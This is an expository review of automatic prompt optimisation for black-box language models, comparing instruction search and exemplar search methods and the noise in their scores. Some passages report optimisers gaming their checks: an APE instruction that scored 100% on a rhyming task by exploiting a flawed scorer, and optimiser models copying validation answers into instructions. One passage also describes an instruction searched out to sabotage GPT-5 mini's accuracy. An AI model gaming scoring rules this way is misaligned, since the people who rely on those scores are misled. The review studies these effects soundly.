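# Optimising instructions and exemplars together in prompts for black-box language models

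## Prompts, exemplars and search through an API

A prompt is the text given to a large language model. Prompt optimisation is the automated search for the prompt that gets the best answers from a given model on a given task. The search can cover both the instruction, which describes the task or how to answer, and the exemplars, which are questions with answers for the model to imitate. Many papers call exemplars demonstrations or shots. Developers who can use a model only through an API (a programming interface that takes in text and returns text) have no access to its inner workings, so the instruction and exemplars are most of what they control.

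In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, or exemplars, in the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. Instructions became a serious alternative to exemplars from about 2022, as developers began to train models specifically to follow them.

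In the same year, researchers at Google wrote exemplars whose answers spelled out the intermediate steps, or chain of thought. Models given these exemplars, called reasoning demonstrations, wrote out their own steps before the final answer and solved more multi-step problems. A few months later, another group found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" also worked without exemplars. An instruction can thus provide some of the benefit of exemplars, which makes it hard to say in advance whether a search should focus on instructions or exemplars.

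### Notation and objective

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, a comparison of search methods from Google, write a prompt as

P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x]

Here I is the instruction, e₁ to eₖ are the k exemplars, and x is the query, the question that the model has to answer now. A prompt with k = 0 is "zero-shot". A small arithmetic prompt with one exemplar looks like this:

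| Part | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | I | Work out the value of the expression. Subtracting a negative number is the same as adding it. |
| Exemplar | e₁ | (4 − −3) × (2 + −5) = 7 × −3 = −21. Answer: −21 |
| Query | x | (6 + −2) × (1 − −4) = |

The model receives the three texts joined together and should continue with 4 × 5 = 20. The exemplar applies the instruction's rule about negative numbers. It also shows that the model should write the intermediate product and end with the word "Answer", neither of which the instruction specifies.

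The bracket notation does not show the prompt's layout. For some search methods, Wan and colleagues placed the instruction once, at the top; for others, they placed it at the start of the answer and repeated it in every exemplar. Layout can affect scores, so a difference between two methods may partly reflect their templates.

To compare prompts, a search needs a validation set: n labelled questions x₁ to xₙ with their correct answers y₁ to yₙ. It also needs a scoring rule g, which in the simplest case gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write f for the target model, the model whose answers the prompt should improve, and E for the ordered list of exemplars. The search then looks for

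(I\*, E\*) = the pair (I, E) that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ g( f([I, E, xᵢ]), yᵢ )

A prompt's score is the average score of the target model's answers when each validation question is put into the prompt. Computing this average for one prompt is called a prompt evaluation, the usual unit of search effort, and takes n calls to the target model, one per validation question.

*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that evolves prompts over several generations. It defines the set of possible prompts as every instruction paired with every list of exemplars, from length zero up to a fixed maximum. The search therefore includes zero-shot prompts and can choose the number of exemplars as well as their content. The paper also distinguishes the true goal, the expected score on new questions of the same kind, from the validation average, which only estimates it. The score to report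 comes from a separate test set that the search never uses.

Methods differ in which parts of the prompt they vary. An instruction search changes the instruction I and keeps the exemplars E fixed, often as an empty set, while an exemplar search changes E and keeps I fixed. A joint search changes both and scores them together. A staged search settles one part, then optimises the other with the first held fixed. Wan and colleagues do this in their main experiments, settling the instruction first.

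### What black-box access rules out

A developer who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how the error would change if the input changed slightly, and use them to improve the prompt. Token probabilities also help, but less. For example, a new instruction might raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40% while the model still outputs the wrong one. A search method can detect this improvement from the probabilities, but not from the output text alone, which is wrong both before and after the change.

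Black-box access, as Wan and colleagues define it, offers neither, since one can only send text and read text back. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of scoring rule that this excludes. One uses the log-probability of the correct answer, and the other uses the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The survey lists APE, an early and influential instruction search, among the methods that have used log-probabilities, so some versions of a method known as "black-box" may not run through a text-only API.

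Access to the leading models has since narrowed. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing tool, states in late 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests for log-probabilities at every setting, and that GPT-5.5 and later models reject such requests whenever they reason before answering. The same models also reject the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Wan and colleagues set temperature to zero for PaLM 2 and Gemini so that a prompt would give much the same answers each time. Without that control, two evaluations of one prompt on the same questions can produce different scores.

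Much of the chain of thought is also hidden. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* says that developers can get at most a summary of it. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models, and current ones omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Anyone turning such a model's answer into an exemplar can therefore copy only the visible part.

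With only API access, a search can still propose prompts and score them. Ramnath and colleagues describe the common loop, which starts from one or more seed prompts, generates variants, evaluates them on the validation set, keeps the best, and repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. New instructions usually come from an optimiser model, a language model that writes or rewrites candidates and may be the same model as the target. New exemplar lists do not require an optimiser model, because the search can draw them from a pool of labelled questions or from self-generated exemplars, which reuse the target model's own correct answers.

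### Examples for the target and examples for the optimiser

Labelled questions can enter this loop at three points, and papers call all of them "examples". Some are included in the target model's prompt, and only these are exemplars. Others go to the optimiser model, which uses them to write an instruction. The rest are used only for scoring, and neither model is given their answers. Three methods illustrate how the same data can be used differently.

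| Method | Labelled examples given to the optimiser model | Exemplars given to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Sample questions, beside earlier instructions and their scores | None |
| ProTeGi | Questions that the target model got wrong | A random few from the validation set |
| CAPO | None; only instructions and a task description | Zero up to a fixed maximum, varied by the search |

All three also need labelled questions for scoring. A paper may call its result "zero-shot" because the final prompt holds no exemplars, even though the search used dozens of labelled questions. Wan and colleagues rightly object to this usage, because such a result is not comparable with that of a prompt written without any labelled data. "Few-shot" is also ambiguous. In some instruction-search papers it means that people wrote reasoning demonstrations by hand and supplied them in addition to the validation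 set.

When the optimiser model receives validation questions, it also sometimes copies them into the instruction it writes. Wan and colleagues found this on a task about the correct order of adjectives, with PaLM 2 as the target. ProTeGi's best "instruction" contained four worked validation questions, along with traces of the target model's earlier wrong predictions. The full text scored 84.5%, the copied questions alone 80.5%, and the instruction without them 71.0%. In this case, most of the apparent gain from better wording came from the copied exemplars.

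*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a cruder version, in which optimised prompts copy answers to training questions word for word. Its protocol detects this copying only afterwards, on held-out questions. The paper suggests penalising overlap between the prompt and the training questions during the search.

A milder problem arises when the same set of questions is used both to draw exemplars and to score prompts, as in the experiments of Wan and colleagues. A prompt may then contain the answer to a question used to score it. The effect is small with three exemplars and 50 questions, and the problem does not arise on their separate test set. Zehle and colleagues avoid it by drawing exemplars from one set and scoring prompts on another.

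### The size of the search

If order counts, there are 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ways to choose three exemplars for a prompt from a pool of 50 candidates. Combining these with 20 candidate instructions gives 2,352,000 possible prompts. Scoring every prompt on 50 questions would take nearly 118 million API calls.

In practice, searches test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Wan and colleagues capped each search at 32 prompt evaluations, which would cover about one in 73,500 of the prompts in the example. They used a fifth of each task's questions for validation, so a task with 250 questions would require 32 × 50 = 1,600 calls to the target model. Longer searches can be expensive. Zehle and colleagues estimate that EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search over instructions, needs four to six million input tokens (word fragments) and two to three million output tokens per task. At 2025 prices,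 this cost roughly $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4.

Order multiplies the count by six in this example, so it matters whether order affects the answers. In 2021 researchers reported that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the exemplars changed, and a 2022 study found that some orderings gave nearly the best known results while others did little better than random guessing.

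Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, studied the question again with open models of up to 27 billion parameters and with GPT-5 nano. For each task they took ten sets of exemplars, put each set in ten orders, and tested every combination on 500 questions. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when a fixed set was reordered and about 2.3 when the set was changed. For GPT-5 nano, order had a slightly larger effect (2.3 points) than the choice of set (2.0). These figures are typical spreads and the older ones are extremes, so comparing them does not show how far the problem has shrunk. A search also cannot reuse a good ordering elsewhere, because the best ordering for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as an average one on another.

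### The noise in each score

A validation score is an estimate from a small sample. If a prompt's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy and 50 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions, and reducing it to one percentage point requires 2,100 questions.

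Because a search scores its candidates on the same questions, some of this error cancels. An unusually hard batch lowers every score without changing the ranking. The remaining error comes from questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of the measured difference between two prompts as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of such questions, Δ is the true gap in accuracy and n is the number of questions. In its experiments, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, the numerator was between about 0.03 and 0.2. With 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is therefore between 2.4 and 6.3 percentage points, as large as many of the gains that prompt searches report.

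The same arithmetic applies to the ordering experiment. If two equally good orderings give different results on 50 of 500 questions, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so part of the two-point spread that Li and colleagues found is probably sampling noise.

Choosing the highest-scoring prompt increases the error, because the winner's score tends to be inflated by luck. If every candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best of four will score about 1.03 standard errors too high on average, the best of 16 about 1.77, and the best of 32 about 2.07. With 50 questions, the best of 32 equal prompts would appear to reach about 83%. In practice, candidates share questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the winner's lead is smaller, but its score is still biased upward. Hu and Tang measured this bias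 in complete searches with Qwen2.5 models, where final scores on 16 reused questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points.

Choosing the best of several prompts by test score can overstate its advantage, even when the test set is large. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines whether each of 12 search runs had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. The best of each run's 5 to 17 candidates beat the returned prompt by an average of 2.1 points on 1,000 test examples. After correcting for choosing the best candidate on those same examples, the average advantage was −0.1 points.

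With a fixed number of calls, testing more prompts means measuring each one less precisely. The 1,600 calls used to test 32 prompts on 50 questions could instead test eight prompts on 200 questions. Under the same assumption of equal prompts and independent errors, the amount by which the winner's score is expected to overstate its accuracy would fall from about 13 points to under five, but the search would cover only a quarter as many prompts.

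## The case for optimising the instruction alone

Most early prompt optimisers for models behind an API searched only for better instructions. Their developers gave mainly practical reasons for leaving exemplars out and seldom claimed that exemplars do not help. A stronger case appeared in 2025, when an optimiser that learns from the target model's mistakes produced instructions that outscored the prompts from a leading optimiser that searches for instructions and exemplars together.

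### Five search loops

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE. The method gives an optimiser model five questions with their answers and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those answers. It samples about 50 candidate instructions, scores them on a small batch of labelled questions, and uses further questions to score only the promising ones. An optional step generates paraphrases of the best candidates, but this added little. During the search, the target model receives an instruction and a question, with no exemplars. On 24 short language tasks with InstructGPT, APE's instructions had a typical accuracy of 81%, against 75% for instructions written by people.

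ProTeGi works from mistakes. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, start from a prompt that an engineer wrote in one quick pass, and then repeat four steps:

1. Run the prompt on 64 labelled examples and collect the wrong answers.
2. Give the optimiser model four errors at a time and ask why the prompt could have caused them.
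3. Ask it to edit the prompt to fix each problem it named, and then to paraphrase the edited versions.
4. Score a sample of the new prompts and carry the best four into the next round.

The paper calls the written criticism a "gradient", by analogy with numerical gradients, though the method computes none. The target model's prompt also contains two labelled examples, which the experimenters drew at random and kept fixed throughout the search.

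Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, replaced criticism with a record of past attempts. Their method, OPRO, gives the optimiser model the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three random labelled questions that illustrate the task. At each step, the model writes eight new instructions, which OPRO scores and uses to update the list.

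OPRO's best-known instruction is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With it, PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. A full search of 200 steps, which generates eight instructions per step and scores each on about 260 problems, could take more than 400,000 calls to the target model.

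*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts evolutionary algorithms to search for better instructions. The search begins with a population of instructions, some written by people and some by a model. In the genetic version, it picks two parents, favouring those with high scores, and asks a language model to combine them and alter the result. It then keeps the best of the old and new instructions. In a second version, the model compares two instructions and alters only the parts where they differ, on the theory that the shared parts are the ones that work. Neither version changes exemplars.

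PromptAgent, also from 2023, treats the search as planning. Each prompt is a node in a tree, and each branch is a revision that the optimiser model wrote in response to a batch of the target model's errors. The search scores new prompts on held-out questions and passes the scores back up the tree, so that later rounds favour branches that led to good prompts. PromptAgent aims to produce a long instruction without exemplars, of the kind a domain expert might write.

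| Method | Source of new wording | What happens to exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Guesses at the instruction behind five question–answer pairs | Absent from the target's prompt; the optimiser model gets the five pairs |
| ProTeGi | Criticism of errors, then edits | Two chosen at random, then fixed |
| OPRO | A scored list of earlier instructions | Absent from the target's prompt; the optimiser model gets three random questions per step |
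| EvoPrompt | Combination and mutation of existing instructions | Outside the search; the optimiser model gets none |
| PromptAgent | Tree search over error-driven revisions | Absent from the target's prompt; the optimiser model gets errors |

### The reasons for leaving exemplars alone

Pryzant and colleagues optimise only the instruction because their algorithm concerns the language of prompts, and they treat choosing good examples as a different problem. They still include a random pair because, they say, anyone with training data would normally put some of it in the prompt. Holding the exemplars constant is sound experimental design, because any change in score must then come from the wording or from noise. However, it is a safe guide to practice only if a good instruction remains good when the exemplars change.

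Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding exemplars to instructions that APE had selected without them. On 21 of 24 tasks, the combination did about as well as exemplars alone, or better. On the other three, adding exemplars reduced accuracy. The worst case was a task that asked for a rhyming word. APE had found an instruction to return the input word with a capital letter, which scored 100% because the scoring rule counted a word as rhyming with itself. The exemplars gave different words that rhymed with the input, which contradicted the instruction, and accuracy fell to 3%.

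A second reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to need no exemplars. Pryzant and colleagues ran ProTeGi with four OpenAI models on the task of detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. The F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.55 with the original GPT-3, 0.75 with InstructGPT, 0.85 with ChatGPT and 0.88 with GPT-4. The largest gain, from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, came with training to follow instructions. However, the scores also reflect the models' general ability, and all four prompts contained the same kind of random exemplars, so the experiment cannot show that exemplars had become unnecessary.

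An instruction without exemplars is also cheaper to use, because the search for it is a one-off cost while exemplars lengthen every query. Five exemplars of 200 tokens each add a billion input tokens over a million queries. Zhou and colleagues describe APE as a way to condense examples into a short instruction, and found that its instructions could match the accuracy of five exemplars with up to five times fewer tokens. The saving is substantial for a busy service but hardly matters for a few hundred queries.

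Instructions are also easier for people to inspect. Guo and colleagues list readability as an advantage of their method over methods that tune strings of numbers instead of words. A reader can spot a bad rule before anyone uses it. In one ProTeGi run, the optimiser model responded to a missed jailbreak about child grooming by rewriting the whole task as detecting messages about grooming. A reader would notice that error, and would also see that the APE instruction about capital letters has nothing to do with rhyme.

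However, readers cannot reliably predict which instruction will score well. With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together". An instruction that merged the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%. All three are clear, and their meanings don't explain the differences.

The last reason, implicit in the design of the loops, is that rewriting text works better for instructions than for exemplars. A language model can paraphrase an instruction or merge two of them, and the result will usually still describe the task. But changing one number in a worked sum makes its answer wrong. The main decisions about exemplars are which ones to include and in what order, and rewriting does not help with either. This does not make exemplars hard to search, because there are far fewer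 short lists from a pool of 50 examples than possible instructions, and a program can draw such lists at random without an optimiser model.

### Labelled data behind "zero-shot" prompts

Wan and colleagues' objection to the term "zero-shot" applies to these searches, which use nontrivial amounts of labelled data. OPRO used about 260 labelled problems for GSM8K and a fifth of the examples in each task of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. Yang and colleagues accept that needing such data is a limitation, and say that a search needs at least tens of examples to avoid severe overfitting. Even with that many, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the questions used in the search than on the test questions.

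Zhou and colleagues state that APE's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, are not "true few-shot learning", because APE used 100 of the test's questions to find its instructions. ProTeGi's prompts are not zero-shot even in the narrow sense of containing no exemplars. The target model's prompt has a section for two examples, although ProTeGi asks the optimiser model for help with a "zero-shot classifier".

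Instruction search therefore does not reduce the number of labels needed. A developer who has 50 labelled questions for scoring can put three of them in the prompt without labelling any more. A fair comparison is between an optimised instruction and a prompt with exemplars from the same data. The instruction-only prompt is still shorter and easier to inspect, because these advantages depend only on the final prompt.

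Withholding labelled examples from the optimiser model can also hurt the search. Yang and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on GSM8K from two generic starting instructions, and its prompts got worse. They blame the lack of examples, which left the optimiser model with no information about the task. On a set of questions about sports, they started from instructions that named the task, and one version of EvoPrompt improved on them. Yang and colleagues developed a rival method, but Guo and colleagues also rely on good human-written instructions to start EvoPrompt's search.

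### GEPA: reflection on complete runs

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine ProTeGi's use of written criticism with an evolving population of prompts. Their method can optimise a system that calls a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. Its unit of cost is the rollout, which is one run of the whole system on one question, including the scoring. The algorithm works as follows:

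1. Divide the labelled data into a feedback set, for learning, and a validation set.
2. Score the starting prompt on every validation question.
3. Select a parent from the prompts found so far, by a rule explained below.
4. Run it on three questions from the feedback set, and record the reasoning, any tool outputs, the scores and any written feedback from the scoring program.
5. Give this record to the optimiser model, which works out what went wrong or right and writes a new instruction for one of the system's prompts.
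6. Run the new version on the same three questions. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, discard it.
7. Repeat until the rollouts run out, and return the prompt with the best validation average.

The rule for choosing parents gives the method the second half of its name, Genetic-Pareto. Suppose that three prompts have been tried on four validation questions, with these scores:

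| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

B drops out, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A has the top score on three questions and C on one, so the search picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. C has the lowest average, but it may contain a rule that A lacks. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this selection method gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points when the search always chose the prompt with the highest average.

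GEPA changes only the instructions. In one question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search was only a request for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded this prompt into a page of guidance, including advice to look for documents that the first search had missed and to avoid paraphrasing the original question.

### GEPA against MIPROv2

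Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser that searches over combinations of instructions and exemplar sets. They also ran MIPROv2 without exemplars. The table gives test scores in percent with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2, instruction only | MIPROv2, both parts | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
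| IFBench (precise rules for the output) | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat the joint search on all six tasks, by an average of 6.5 points. With Qwen3 8B, it also scored higher on all six, averaging 54.9% against 47.8% for MIPROv2 and 45.2% for the starting prompts.

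Agrawal and colleagues attribute the success of instructions partly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and at reflecting on their own output. But better instruction-following alone did not make exemplars redundant, since the two MIPROv2 columns show that adding them raised its average by 1.5 points. That gain came entirely from HotpotQA, where exemplars added 20 points. On the other five tasks, the instruction-only version averaged 61.0% and the joint version 58.8%. Exemplars were of little use or harmful on those five tasks, while GEPA's better-written instructions did well on all six.

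GEPA and MIPROv2 had nearly equal budgets. Agrawal and colleagues recorded how many rollouts MIPROv2 used on each task, between about 2,300 and 6,900, and capped GEPA at the same number. The counts differed by at most about 10%. The experiments with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for GEPA and $76 for MIPROv2.

However, the two methods did not receive the same information. GEPA's optimiser model got written feedback, such as which relevant documents the system had failed to retrieve, while MIPROv2 relied mainly on overall scores. Two other optimisers, TextGrad and Trace, received the same feedback as GEPA except feedback on individual steps, which they do not support. They averaged 59.1% and 56.3%, close to MIPROv2. Written feedback alone therefore does not explain GEPA's lead.

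Some of the individual margins are also small. HoVer has 300 test examples, so if the two prompts' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about four points. GEPA's lead there is only 3.3 points. AIME-2025 has only 30 distinct problems, which the experimenters ran five times each, so a lead of eight points amounts to 2.4 problems. The consistent direction of the differences across six tasks and two models is better evidence than any single result.

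A more important gap is that no version of GEPA in the comparison adds exemplars to the finished instruction, so exemplars might still improve GEPA's own prompts. The results show only that a good instruction search can beat a joint search that writes weaker instructions.

### Length, transfer and fragility

GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, whose tokens mostly belong to exemplars. The paper is inconsistent about the overall difference: GEPA's prompts are around 33% shorter according to the text, but less than 33% of the size according to the caption of the corresponding graph. Either way, they are short only compared with prompts that contain several long exemplars. GEPA prompts the optimiser model to record all "niche and domain specific factual information" in the instruction, which makes the instruction longer.

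Agrawal and colleagues also tested how well the prompts generalised to new questions. Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that optimised exemplars lost less accuracy between validation and test than optimised instructions did. GEPA's instructions, however, lost less than optimised exemplars did.

GEPA's instructions also transferred well between models. Those written with and for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimising for GPT-4.1 mini directly. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues found large losses when they moved APE's instructions between InstructGPT and GPT-3. GPT-3 did best with odd instructions that it had generated for itself. The contrast fits the view that newer models respond to what an instruction means, although the optimisers and tasks also differed.

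Newer models can still react strangely to clear text. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on AIME-2025 while still stating the task correctly. The instruction it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

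### Does the optimiser model need examples?

GEPA keeps exemplars out of the target model's prompt but gives the optimiser model many examples of the target's behaviour. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested whether the optimiser needs these examples. They used a search similar to GEPA's, with Qwen3.5-9B as both target and optimiser and extended reasoning switched off. In each of 20 rounds, the target answered 20 training questions and the optimiser wrote five new instructions. They compared nine versions of the search, which differed in what the optimiser was shown and how the search chose among its instructions.

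The table gives average gains in test accuracy for five of the versions. The last column, calculated from the scores on each dataset, excludes LiveBench-Math, where the gains were much larger than elsewhere.

| What the optimiser model saw | Gain on five datasets | Gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Random mix | 3.7 | 1.2 |
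| No examples, but the search tested each new instruction on three | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No examples and no such test | 1.4 | 0.1 |

On LiveBench-Math, using failures as evidence raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%, compared with 46.3% for the version that wrote instructions without examples and then tested them on three. On the other four datasets, that version gained at least as much on average as the versions that used examples to write theirs. It also tied for the best average rank in accuracy across all five datasets.

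Labelled questions seem to matter more consistently for choosing instructions than for writing them. The bottom two rows support this, though they differ in more than one way. Without the three-question test, the search could not compare the five new instructions, so it passed the first one on to the full validation set.

These differences are small, and each comes from a single search. The starting prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 65.3% in one set of three evaluations and 66.4% in another, so gaps of about a point mean little. The versions also ran for the same number of rounds but used different numbers of model calls.

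The results appear to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that removing the three sample questions from OPRO's requests clearly hurt the search. But the two searches gave the optimiser model different information. OPRO could start from an empty instruction, so without sample questions the optimiser model had to infer the task from earlier instructions and their scores. Zhou and Cheng always supplied a description of the task and the current instruction. A stronger optimiser model may also need less information about the task.

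### Synthetic examples as training material

If examples are useful mainly as evidence for the optimiser model, generating more of them can help the search. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) does this with a system called Forge. Forge runs a loop much like GEPA's and also keeps a list of failure modes. Each entry pairs a general description of what went wrong with the failed runs that support it. When the best validation score stops rising, a model with access to search tools writes new labelled questions about those failure modes. A second model checks each question and its answer before they join the training data.

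One case from HotpotQA shows how this works. The system had to name the actor who played Marty McFly and co-hosted a certain awards ceremony. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded this as a failure to give a name in the required form, and wrote four kinds of question about it:

- **The same requirement in a new setting:** a question about a different actor that also asks for the full name.
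- **A contrasting case:** a question about Whoopi Goldberg that asks for her professional name, so that giving the full birth name would be wrong.
- **A minimal change:** the original clues about Fox, but with a request for the name he uses professionally.
- **Distractors:** a question about the musician Prince, with extra articles about other people called Prince.

A search based only on the original failure might produce an instruction to always give full names. The contrasting cases push it towards a more accurate rule, to give whichever form of the name the question requests. The target model answers the new questions during the search, and the optimiser model learns from the target model's mistakes. Forge does not add these questions to the target model's prompt as exemplars, and it keeps them out of the validation set so that they cannot inflate the scores used to select the prompt.

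Forge raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 16.5 points over the starting prompts, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target and GPT-5.5 as the optimiser model. It beat the three other optimisers tested, including GEPA and MIPROv2, by 4.9 to 8.8 points. Adding Forge's synthetic questions to the training data of other prompt optimisers also improved the results in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. Yuan and Qian allowed the competing methods similar numbers of target-model evaluations, but that count excludes the work of writing and checking the synthetic questions.

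## The case for starting from the exemplars

When a model answers a labelled question correctly, its worked answer can serve as an exemplar. Several research groups have therefore built searches that optimise exemplars first and add instructions later. In their experiments, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024, exemplars usually raised scores more than instructions did.

### Exemplars from the model's own answers

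Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, present a programming framework for systems that call a language model in several steps. A DSPy program consists of modules, each with its own prompt. The framework can make exemplars for every module from a training set that holds only questions and final answers, by a process that Khattab and colleagues call bootstrapping:

1. Run the program on a training question, with no exemplars in its prompts.
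2. Record what went into and came out of each module.
3. Score the final answer.
4. If the answer is right, keep each module's input and output as a candidate exemplar for that module. If not, discard the whole run.
5. Repeat with other questions until there are enough candidates.

Suppose that one module writes a search query and another answers the question from the passages it finds. The training set contains no example queries to imitate. But if the final answer is right, the query probably found something useful, so it can become an exemplar for the first module. This requires only extra model calls, with no human labelling. However, a right answer does not guarantee that the steps before it were sound.

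A program that succeeds half the time needs about 16 runs to produce eight exemplars. On harder tasks, DSPy can try each question several times at a high temperature. It can also bootstrap twice, using the program from the first round to answer the training questions in the second.

To choose among the candidates, DSPy's random search assembles sets of exemplars, scores each set on validation questions and returns the best. The experiments used 10 to 20 sets and 150 to 300 validation questions, which required a few thousand program runs and took at most tens of minutes.

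Khattab and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, with 200 training questions and 300 for validation. The table gives validation accuracy in percent for a program that writes a chain of thought before its answer.

| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Eight random questions with answers but no reasoning | 63.0 | 27.3 |
| Eight random questions with human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 34.3 |
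| Bootstrapped, chosen by random search | 80.3 | 43.3 |

The bottom row has an advantage because the search chose its exemplars on the same 300 questions. On the test set, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with bootstrapped exemplars and 72.4% with human-written reasoning. Both figures are well below the validation scores, so the validation questions were probably easier, and selection explains little of the drop.

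Exemplars can also teach a model behaviour that isn't in the instruction. A simpler program that prompted GPT-3.5 for the answer alone scored 24.0% on the validation questions, and 64.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. Khattab and colleagues inspected the new prompts and found reasoning in the space meant for the answer. Only the final number was scored, so responses that included reasoning before it could pass and become exemplars. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the instruction produces a similar change.

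### Choosing by similarity or diversity

Random search evaluates a set of exemplars by the score it produces. Evaluating exemplars by their content takes less computation. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) introduced KATE, which picks new exemplars for every query. An encoder turns the query and all the labelled questions into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The labelled questions nearest to the query go into the prompt with their answers. *STAYKATE* (2024), which covers scientific texts, combines this retrieval with a fixed group of representative exemplars and ranks the retrieved ones from least to most similar to the query.

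Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, give three reasons to use one fixed list of exemplars for the whole task instead of retrieving exemplars for each query. Retrieval adds work to every query and sends more of the developer's labelled data to the company that runs the model. It also usually orders the exemplars by a rule of thumb, without testing whether another order would do better.

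Similar exemplars may also repeat one another. Diversity methods therefore rate a whole set and favour relevant exemplars that differ from each other. Wu and colleagues adapted one such method, the determinantal point process, to choose a fixed list. They also adapted similarity selection by taking the ten labelled questions closest on average to the validation questions and testing random lists drawn from those ten.

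Average test accuracy on four unfamiliar tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo was 24.1% for diversity, 35.6% for plain random search, 36.9% for similarity and 43.8% for their own method, EASE.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the diversity method and two similar methods did badly because they ignore order. A simpler explanation is that these three chose a single list by formula, while the remaining methods tried up to 165 lists on the target model and kept the best. The result is better evidence for scoring lists on the target model than for any theory about order.

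### How EASE searches ordered lists

There are about nine billion ways to choose and order five exemplars from a pool of 100. EASE treats each ordered list as a single input and learns to predict its score, so that it can spend its 165 prompt evaluations on promising lists. It works as follows:

1. Score a few random lists on the validation set, which has 20 questions.
2. Join the exemplars of each list into one text and turn the text into a vector with an embedding model. The same exemplars in another order give a different vector.
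3. Train a small neural network to predict a list's score from its vector, using all the scores so far.
4. Draw 50,000 new lists at random and keep those whose exemplars most resemble the validation questions.
5. For each remaining list, compute the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, and evaluate the list with the highest total on the target model.
6. Add the new score to the data and return to step 3. When the budget runs out, return the list with the best validation score.

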